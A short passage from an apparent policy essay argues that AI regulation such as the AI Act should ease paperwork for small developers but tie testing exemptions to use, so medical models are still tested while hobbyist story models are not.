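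The case for exempting small developers is strongest for general paperwork. During the negotiations over the AI Act, Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* argued that duties a large company's compliance department could manage were unlikely to be feasible for everyday developers and independent researchers. Stability AI publishes open models, so it had an interest in lighter rules, but fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small developers. A $50,000 cost that is trivial for a company with a thousand employees could put a five-person company out of business.

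A small company's medical assistant can hurt a patient as badly as a large company's. A developer's small size is a good reason to simplify forms, provide free test suites and waive fees, but not to exempt a medical product from a test that takes an afternoon. The exemption could instead depend on use, so that a hobbyist who shares a story-writing model would not have to test it, while anyone who sells a model to clinics would have to test it first.
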